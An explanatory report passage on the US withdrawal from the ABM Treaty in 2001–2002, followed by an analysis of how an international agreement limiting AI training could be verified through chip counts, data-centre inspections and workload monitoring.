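This tied a technical agreement to a political fight, because the statements on interceptor speeds could take effect only together with the memorandum, which all five countries had to ratify. Ukraine ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU*. But Clinton had decided not to send the package to the Senate until the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on further cuts in nuclear forces.

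The Russian parliament did not do so until April 2000. By then the administration was seeking further changes to the ABM Treaty, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it might hold the agreements back while talks continued. Some senators also wanted to use a debate on the memorandum to reopen the whole treaty, so a defeat could have damaged the treaty more than the delay did. Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the agreements, and neither the line between theatre and strategic defences nor the list of successor states ever took effect.

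## The withdrawal of 2001 and 2002

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with little interest in the 1997 agreements, which Clinton had never submitted to the Senate. He wanted missile defences that the treaty would have forbidden however the two sides defined its limits. The treaty had a withdrawal clause, and he invoked it before the end of the year.

### What Article XV required

Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) gave the treaty unlimited duration but let each party withdraw "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its "supreme interests". The departing party had to give six months' notice and describe those events in the notice.

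The words "if it decides" in the withdrawal clause left the judgment to the government that wanted to leave. It could leave without the other party's consent, even if the other party had complied with the treaty. Neither the Standing Consultative Commission nor any court could reject its reasons. But it had to name events connected with missile defence, so it could not cite a trade quarrel. It also had to put its reasons in writing, where allies and its own legislators could criticise them.

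Article XV was fairly strict by the standards of its time. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) explains that many treaties allow withdrawal on notice, but that the condition about extraordinary events is unusual outside arms control. Even some arms control treaties require less. A party can leave the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without stating its reasons.

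The six-month notice period gave the other side little time to respond, but a departing party would still need years after it ended to build a nationwide defence.

### New missiles and the Alaska plan

In July 1998 a commission that Congress had set up under former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld concluded that North Korea and Iran could each build a missile able to reach American territory within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the United States might get little or no warning. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepodong-1, over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised American analysts and made the commission's findings much harder to dismiss.

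*Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, Kile's chapter in the 2002 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a consensus that grew in Washington over these years. Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 by large majorities. The act committed the United States to deploy a defence of its whole territory against a limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". Article I of the treaty banned any defence of the whole territory, even a limited one.

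The Clinton administration planned to put 100 interceptors at one site in Alaska and a new tracking radar on Shemya Island, where the Cobra Dane radar already stood. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that a system of this size would cost $23 billion to $25 billion to build and run until 2015. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors at one site, but the Alaskan location violated it because a permitted site had to surround either the national capital or a field of missile silos, and Alaska had neither. Shemya also lay far outside the treaty's 150-kilometre radius for any site on the Alaskan mainland.

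Clinton's officials described the treaty changes they needed as modest. They asked Russia to let the United States move its permitted site, and the plan also required looser rules on radars and satellite sensors. Russia refused. Two interception tests failed in 2000, and that August the Pentagon's test office concluded that the technology was too immature to predict a realistic deployment date. In September Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

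### How Bush decided

Bush had campaigned for broader defences than Clinton's, to protect allies as well as the United States. In May 2001 he said he favoured several layers of defence and saw "substantial advantages" in destroying missiles during the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. An interceptor has only a few minutes to do this, so it must start close to the launch site. The obvious places for it are ships, aircraft and satellites, but Article V banned developing or testing ABM weapons on any of them.

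Bush first met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Slovenia on 16 June 2001. According to the American record, *Restricted Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001), Putin asked what the treaty prevented the United States from doing and suggested that specialists work through the question. Bush gave one technical example, interception soon after launch, and otherwise made a political case. He said that the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability" and that the two countries were no longer enemies. Putin said he had visited North Korea because Washington was using that country's missile programme "as an excuse to abrogate the ABM Treaty".

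The specialists met through the summer and achieved little. Russian officials complained that the Americans would not describe the system they planned to build and had no real proposal beyond both countries leaving the treaty together. American officials suspected Russia of stalling. In August John Bolton, an under secretary of state, reportedly told Russian officials that they had until November to agree to a joint withdrawal. The White House denied that this was an ultimatum, but Bush announced that he would leave the treaty "at a time convenient to America".

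Bush had declared his intention before the terrorist attacks of 11 September. The attackers used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped, and both supporters and critics of missile defence claimed that the attacks had proved them right. The attacks had their clearest effect in Congress, where Senate Democrats had added a provision to the annual defence bill that barred any test violating the treaty unless Congress approved it. The provision was much like the Nunn-Levin limit of 1987. After the attacks, Levin agreed to drop it to show unity. Congress then approved $7.8 billion for missile defence, $2.5 billion more than the year before.

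In October 2001 newspapers reported that Rumsfeld, again Secretary of Defense, had postponed three tests that would have violated the ABM Treaty. In one, a radar on a Navy ship would have tracked an interceptor while a radar at Vandenberg, a base in California, tracked the target. The treaty barred Navy radars from such work, and Vandenberg was not an agreed ABM test range. The postponement kept the United States in compliance and gave Rumsfeld a concrete example of what the treaty prevented.

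On 8 November, Bush gave Putin two options by telephone, according to a transcript from the National Security Archive (2001). If Russia agreed that the United States could test "freely and without any restrictions", Washington would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". Otherwise, Bush would withdraw so that testing could begin after the six months' notice. Under the first option, the United States would have tested with Russia's consent and only delayed its withdrawal, although Meduza's *'We speak of our friendship'* (2026) describes this as testing in violation of the treaty.

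The two presidents met again in Washington and at Bush's ranch in Texas a few days later. Kile reports that the high-level talks broke down over testing. Russia would not accept unrestricted tests and wanted to go through the American programme item by item. The Bush administration refused because it feared this would give Moscow a veto over any test that Moscow considered a violation. According to a senior American official, both sides concluded that a treaty written to prevent a nationwide defence could not accommodate an ambitious programme to test one.

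Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, told reporters on 15 November that the United States would have to escape the treaty's constraints "one way or another" (White House, *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice*, 2001). Bush's advisers seem to have differed mainly over how to leave. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* describes Rumsfeld as the treaty's most outspoken opponent in the administration and Secretary of State Colin Powell as probably the least willing to leave without Russia. Rumsfeld admitted that the administration had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way for both countries to withdraw together.

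### The notices of 13 December

Kellerhals's *U.S. Will Withdraw From 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* reports that the American ambassador gave Russia formal notice at 4.30 a.m. Washington time on 13 December 2001. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus received theirs at nine, and Bush spoke in the White House Rose Garden an hour later. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces the text of the notes, and the table shows it beside Article XV.

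| Article XV | The American notes |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary events | Since 1972 "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were seeking them, and a number of states were developing ballistic missiles |
| Related to the treaty's subject matter | Some of the missiles were long-range, and could deliver such weapons |
| Supreme interests in jeopardy | The events posed "a direct threat to the territory and security of the United States" |
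| Six months' notice | Withdrawal would take effect six months from the date of the notes |

The notes met the formal requirements, but the reasons they gave were very general. They named no country, missile or launch, not even the North Korean launch of 1998. They mostly described a gradual trend over nearly thirty years. The State Department added that some of the unnamed entities had "recently" shown they were ready to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. This presumably referred to the events of that autumn, none of which involved a missile.

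Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, told reporters the day before the announcement that he did not think these threats met the "supreme interests" test. Biden and Levin also noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat to the country. But Biden conceded that this was only a "nice legal argument" and would probably not stop the president. Article XV let the United States decide for itself whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and it had decided that they were.

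The notes did not allege any Russian violation and described the relationship with Moscow as "cooperative rather than adversarial". Bush (2001) did not mention violations either in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. He complained that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability" to develop defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Bush had a diplomatic reason to leave out old grievances, since he wanted Putin's help in Afghanistan. Still, a government leaving because of cheating would have had good reason to record it, and Reagan's lawyers had spent much of 1988 considering how to do so.

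The administration's notes also weakened the argument that the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, because a country does not need to withdraw from a treaty that no longer exists.

### Putin's reply and the lawsuit

Putin answered on television the same day, and Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated the text there (Lavrov 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). Putin accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to withdraw, and called the decision "mistaken" but expected. He said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to get through a missile defence. He had refused to withdraw jointly because he wanted to preserve the body of disarmament law. He asked for a legally binding agreement on offensive weapons, limiting each side to 1,500 to 2,200 warheads.

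Putin had practical reasons for restraint. Russia's nuclear forces were going to shrink for lack of money whatever the United States did, and he wanted economic ties with the West and a larger role alongside NATO. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov dismissed the American system as a "myth" and said an arms race would waste money. Others in Moscow were angrier. Alexei Arbatov, a senior member of parliament's defence committee, expected the decision to strengthen those who argued that nobody could trust the United States.

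Ivanov also worried about the precedent. If one country did not abide by agreements, he asked, "why should we?" But the United States had followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, so the precedent it set was leaving legally for loosely stated reasons. Two weeks before the notices, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, to preserve the treaty. American allies said little in public, which one European diplomat attributed to "resignation" rather than support.

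Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he could not end a treaty without Congress. The Constitution explains how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. Senator Barry Goldwater and others had brought a similar case against President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered that case dismissed in 1979, but no majority of the justices agreed on a reason.

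On 30 December 2002 Judge John Bates dismissed the new case, Kucinich v. Bush, without deciding the constitutional question. He held that the 32 members of Congress had no standing to sue because any injury was to Congress as an institution, not to them personally. He also considered the question a political one that courts should leave alone, particularly when Congress itself had not claimed that Bush had taken away any of its rights. The members decided in January not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association (2003).

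Neither chamber of Congress voted to claim a role in the decision to leave the ABM Treaty. Congress had done much more to protect its role in interpreting treaties, above all through the condition the Senate placed on the INF Treaty in 1988.

### Whether the disputes ended the treaty

The compliance disputes damaged the treaty, and one explanation for its end is that they weakened support for it. Years of public accusations gave Republicans reasons to think that the treaty restrained only the United States, and the Senate fight that stopped the 1997 agreements was partly about which theatre defences were legal. The talks of November 2001 also failed partly because the Bush administration did not want to argue with Moscow about individual tests. Twelve years of complaints about a single type of Soviet air-defence radar make that reluctance easier to understand.

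Soviet cheating does not explain the withdrawal well. Moscow agreed to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1989, twelve years before Bush gave notice. The United States was more likely to leave over cheating in 1988, when the radar was still standing and both American parties considered it illegal, but Reagan did not even declare a material breach. Moreover, Bush objected to the parts of the treaty that were clear. Even if both sides had observed it perfectly for thirty years and agreed on every definition, it would still have banned a nationwide defence based in Alaska.

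Others argue that new threats and technology would have ended the treaty anyway. The best evidence for this is that Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a defence against North Korea, even though he had restored the traditional reading and called the treaty a cornerstone of stability. Both Democrats and Republicans voted for the 1999 law. Putin told the Financial Times that neither terrorists nor "rogue states" had long-range missiles or were likely to get them. He was wrong about North Korea, although it did not test a missile of intercontinental range until July 2017, more than fifteen years after the notices.

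New threats explain why the treaty needed changes better than they explain why Bush abandoned it. Putin said that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal, and Rumsfeld admitted something close to this. Russia's offer was limited, since Ivanov had ruled out any change to the ban on a national missile defence in September 2001. But no American system was close to deployment, so the two governments had time to keep talking. Interception tests had succeeded in July and on 3 December 2001, ten days before the withdrawal notices, but in both tests the mock warhead carried a radio beacon that helped guide the interceptor.

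The third explanation is that many American conservatives had wanted missile defence since the early 1980s, and that this wish motivated both the 1985 reinterpretation and the withdrawal. At an event ten years after the withdrawal, recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker recalled that in 1995 the foundation's missile defence study group had recommended overturning the treaty, and that people "thought we were out of our minds". These were supporters celebrating a success, so they may have exaggerated their part in it. But the recommendation came three years before the Rumsfeld commission and the North Korean launch, so neither can have inspired it.

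The weapons were also similar to those of 1985. The 1985 rereading of the treaty would have allowed tests of lasers in the air and in space, and the 2002 budget included about $600 million for boost-phase defences, among them a laser on an aircraft. Bush could have revived the rereading for that laser, but it would not have covered rocket interceptors on ships or any deployment in Alaska. Withdrawal allowed all three without a legal argument.

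The long-standing wish for missile defence best explains why George W. Bush preferred leaving the treaty to amending it. It does not explain the timing, because Reagan and the elder Bush shared it and stayed in. Leaving had become less risky by 2001. In 1988 the Joint Chiefs had warned that the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defence fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed, but by 2001 Russia could barely afford its existing missiles, and Putin was seeking American cooperation. The new missile threats also brought Bush majority support in Congress. The compliance disputes contributed less than any of these factors.

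### After the treaty

**START II.** The withdrawal's first consequence was the end of START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Putin implied in December 2001 that Russia would no longer consider itself bound by START II once the ABM Treaty ended, and Russia declared this on 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect. The withdrawal was the immediate cause, but START II had already stalled because the Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on the United States ratifying the 1997 agreements, which it never did.

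**The Moscow Treaty.** On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed a short treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. It had no inspection rules of its own. The withdrawal did not set off an immediate arms race, but it did not cause these cuts either, since Bush had announced the same figures the previous November. It may have helped put them into a binding treaty. Bush had been content with parallel promises, but Kile suggests that Putin expected a binding treaty as a reward for his mild reaction to the withdrawal.

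**New Russian weapons.** In 2018 Putin presented an intercontinental glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as responses to the end of the ABM Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) says history appears to support him, because Russia first tested the glider around 2004, two years after the withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favours missile defence, disagrees, arguing that American missile defences have not started arms races and that American restraint did not persuade opponents to stop building offensive weapons.

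The date of the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because two years is a very short time to design and fly an intercontinental glider. The work had probably begun while the treaty was still in force. Russian planners might still have been responding to American missile defence, which they had watched since 1983, but then the treaty's end was only part of what worried them. They were also preparing for defences that did not yet exist. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site.

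In 2001 Powell said American defences were aimed at "irresponsible" smaller states and not at Russia or China, but Russian critics feared that a limited defence would keep growing. In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced a much larger system, later named Golden Dome. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) supports the system because it would defend Americans against "peer and near-peer" nuclear powers. Article I of the ABM Treaty would have banned Golden Dome, but no treaty now in force prohibits it.

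New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined Moscow's offer to keep the limits and that the two countries were not in dialogue. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no arms control negotiations were under way by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

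Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend New START mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American concern about China's growing arsenal. The war has no obvious connection with the ABM Treaty. China's build-up may be connected, because the Carnegie Endowment believes that Beijing is arming partly against future American defences. But China's motives remain uncertain, and China was never a party to the treaty, so nobody can say how much of the build-up would have happened if the United States had stayed in.

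## Data centres as ambiguous facilities in an AI agreement

An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models would apply to data centres, which are harder to judge from outside than the Krasnoyarsk radar was. Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers as it processes huge amounts of data. They can then use the same chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users. An agreement would probably restrict the largest training runs and leave most inference alone. Satellites could photograph the radar's position and direction, but their images cannot show which kind of work a data centre's chips are doing.

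### What is visible from outside

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Location, size, direction and tilt | Location, size, power lines and heat |
| What separates permitted from prohibited use | Location and direction, or purpose if the radar tracked objects in space | What the chips compute, and how much of it |
| Time needed to convert it | Years of construction | No construction, since the operator runs different software |
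| Number of sites | Nine new large Soviet radars by 1986 | Depends on the smallest site the agreement covers |

The largest data centres should be easy to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They think 100,000 of these chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power takes substations and transmission lines that even commercial satellites can see.

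Electricity use reveals much less about what the chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm. American analysts had a similar problem at Sary Shagan, where they could not reliably judge the strength of the laser beams from the electricity supply.

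A worked example shows how little the outside of a data centre would reveal. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take:

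10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same building could serve ordinary users for the other 336 days of the year, with the same roof, power lines and cooling.

The ABM Treaty relied on large radars taking years to build, which gave warning of a breakout. An AI agreement could count on a similar delay only while a data centre was under construction. Once the chips are running, the warning time is the length of the training run, and a lower limit on training compute shortens it. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the site in the example would reach in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in existence might make breakout too quick for other countries to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues decided against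 this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### Distinguishability and integration

Two properties of a dual-use technology affect how hard it is to limit by treaty. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a permitted use from a prohibited one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how quickly it can switch from one use to the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, the other side needs more access to check compliance. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing are likely to learn about many others, so access is riskier for the host.

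The history of arms control has examples of each combination.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: satellites were enough | Battleships between the world wars: each navy relied on its own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted inspectors | Satellites able to attack other satellites: repeated American-Soviet talks failed |

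Large radars had low integration because they were isolated military sites with few uses. Their distinguishability was mixed, since photographs showed a radar's position and tilt but did not fully establish its purpose. The Soviet Union could let American visitors walk through the unfinished buildings at Krasnoyarsk without revealing much else.

AI chips are close to the worst case for a treaty, because training and inference use the same hardware and one data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' private data and government work. However, a treaty on the largest training runs could be limited to sites with thousands of specialised chips. Such sites are much rarer than AI software and in that respect are more like nuclear plants.

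How easily two systems can be told apart can also change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space rockets and its long-range missiles, and American officials thought they would need inspectors to distinguish them. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets still flew from well-known launch pads, so satellites could tell them apart. The Soviet Union did not make this change to help American analysts, but parties to an AI agreement could deliberately make data centres easier to tell apart by requiring some to have a design that suits inference but not training.

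### The cost of opening a site

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough that the other side would probably catch a cheat, but not so much that the other side gains a serious military advantage. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two states will not agree, even when both would be better off with limits.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

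δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the cheat's expected loss. *S* is the value that the agreement creates for the two states by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use it to reward compliance. The cheat loses that reward if its new weapon works (probability *λ* within one period), because everyone then knows, or if the watching state detects the work beforehand (probability *τ*). The right side is the expected gain from cheating, where *W* is what the cheat could get once armed, *V* is what it would get without an agreement, and *k* is the cost of arming. The factor *δ*, slightly below one, gives less weight to the future.

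As an invented example, let *δ* be 0.99, *λ* 0.1, *S* 10 and *k* 1. If a successful cheat gains 40, the agreement holds when the watching state has at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period. If the gain is 80, the chance must be at least 67 per cent. Monitoring therefore has to be better when the gain from cheating is larger, and many people think that a lead in AI could be very valuable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. He points out that if a lead in AI would give its holder a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

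Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they can also expose the host's secrets. A 1951 CIA report, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, warned that the more thorough the inspection, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could count by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles in fixed silos in 1972 because satellites could see the silos. They needed inspectors for the 1987 INF Treaty because the missiles it covered were small and moved on trucks.

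The INF negotiators first had to limit what the inspectors would learn. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Most proposals for checking data centres likewise aim to answer one question about a workload and reveal nothing else. This is harder with AI, because a trained model is a file that a thief could copy, and its training code and data are valuable too.

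### Declared sites and chip counts

A country that declared its data centres would have to show that the declaration was complete and that every listed chip stayed where it was supposed to be. The draft treaty would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would move its covered chips into declared sites. It would also give a new international technical body a register of their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified its destruction.

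Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Under their timetable, governments would register the largest clusters on the first day, those with 100 chips by day 100, and those with 16 only in the second year, well after the 120-day deadline in their own draft treaty. Many countries would therefore probably break the treaty in its first few months because they had not found all their small clusters, and other governments would have to decide whether each omission was an oversight or a deception.

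The threshold is low because a treaty that ignored sites with 1,000 chips would miss sites that could quickly break its main rule. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need only 12 days. Their times are shorter than those in the example above because they assume lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips.

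Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Several data centres can share one training run, so a list of buildings would be less informative than a count of chips. Chips are also easier to follow because few companies are involved in making them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But the count would have to start with chips that have already left the factory. The draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would be enough to fill the data centre in the example.

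Counting chips needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could begin at once if governments let them into data centres, where they would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. A less intrusive method would locate each chip by having it answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This method needs chips that are harder to tamper with than current ones.

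### Inspections and disputes

One visit to Krasnoyarsk could permanently confirm the radar's position, but inspectors would need to stay at a declared data centre because its work can change after they leave. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring, with resident inspectors, cameras, sensors and checks on the operator's records. This has precedents in nuclear oversight. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

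The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would take about 12 days to reach the draft's limit, so these deadlines could matter if someone found the site early. In the Krasnoyarsk case, by contrast, the Soviet Union repeated the same explanation for two years.

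Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. The Standing Consultative Commission had the same limitation. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by having each country run its own verification effort and by giving both countries everything the technical body collects. But if those efforts produced strong suspicions about a closed building, the treaty would provide no way to enter it without the owner's consent.

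Governments would also have to decide how to treat a refusal to cooperate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the other parties could treat it as a sign of a real violation, or define it as a violation in itself. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows the risk of treating refusal as evidence. Before the 2003 war, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that he feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. A country that closed a data centre to inspectors might likewise be hiding a training run or protecting military secrets. Making the refusal itself a violation with a fixed penalty would be safer, because the other parties would not have to guess the motive.

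Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest cases. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access there and relies more on automated checks. Governments might refuse to sign without these limits on access, but the limits would mean fewer inspectors in the buildings the other side would suspect most. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more pessimistic about mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, because detailed rules for them would face severe political obstacles.

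Deciding how many inspections are enough is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two countries also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required inspectors.

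### Checking what the chips did

Knowing exactly where every chip is would not show whether anyone had used them for a banned training run. In the simplest approach to checking this, the operator records what each chip did, inspectors test whether the record is true, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained hours of chip time remain for a violation.

The site in the example has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 69 million of them, or 7.9 per cent. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for a little over 92 per cent of the site's time. At the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run uses only 0.08 per cent of the year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent. The lower limit gives a wider margin before AI becomes dangerous, but at a large site it means inspectors can leave only a hundredth as much time unaccounted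 for.

Inspectors could test the records by repeating a sample of the declared work on other computers and comparing the results. Both countries would have to trust those computers not to leak the models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could also use sensors to check power use against the declared work, and devices on the cables to record the data passing between chips. Software can classify workloads from such measurements. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on an operator trying to disguise its workloads.

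Another option is to restrict what a site can do. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more data to pass between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the data needed for a training run across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to check and monitor the wiring, but they would not have to see any code. Like the ABM Treaty's rule that warning radars face outward, this restriction would make compliance depend on a site's design rather than its use.

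Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to get past all of them. The table gives these studies' readiness estimates.

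| Method | What it would have to show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Possible now, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Nobody knows of a hidden site or run | Little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power monitoring | A large computing site is operating | Possible now for rough detection (Ansari) |
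| Classifying workloads by software | The chips are not training a model | Possible now with a cooperative operator; more engineering needed for others (Ansari) |
| Repeating samples of declared work | The operator's records are true | Technical problems unsolved, and needs computers that both sides trust (Baker and colleagues) |
| Secure processor attached to existing chips | The chips do what the operator declared | Less than two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
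| Meters built into new chips | The total number of operations | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely (Ansari) |

Ansari takes the figures for built-in meters from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. Scher and colleagues use the same report for their own estimate of two to five years, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent. Overall, Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

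Recent work has not much changed this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. According to Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

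AI itself might make the checks less intrusive. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote the draft treaty, suggests that an AI system could classify workloads without leaking sensitive data. The system could read an operator's secret records and tell inspectors only whether the work was permitted, much as the INF sensor reported only whether a missile was banned. But both countries would have to trust the system, and Scher and Thiergart say such methods depend on favourable developments in the technology.

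All these methods assume that training is the main thing to control. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models have become far more capable since then. If inspectors also had to check what finished models were doing, they could no longer treat inference as harmless, and limits on the connections between chips would be much less useful.

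### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of AI agreements often compare chips to nuclear material. Both are expensive, come from few producers, and are needed in large quantities for a large programme. States have accepted IAEA inspectors at more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, even though civilian and military uses can be hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations, for example, can also enrich it for bombs. If the largest AI projects need thousands of chips in a limited number of buildings, inspectors could monitor those buildings too.

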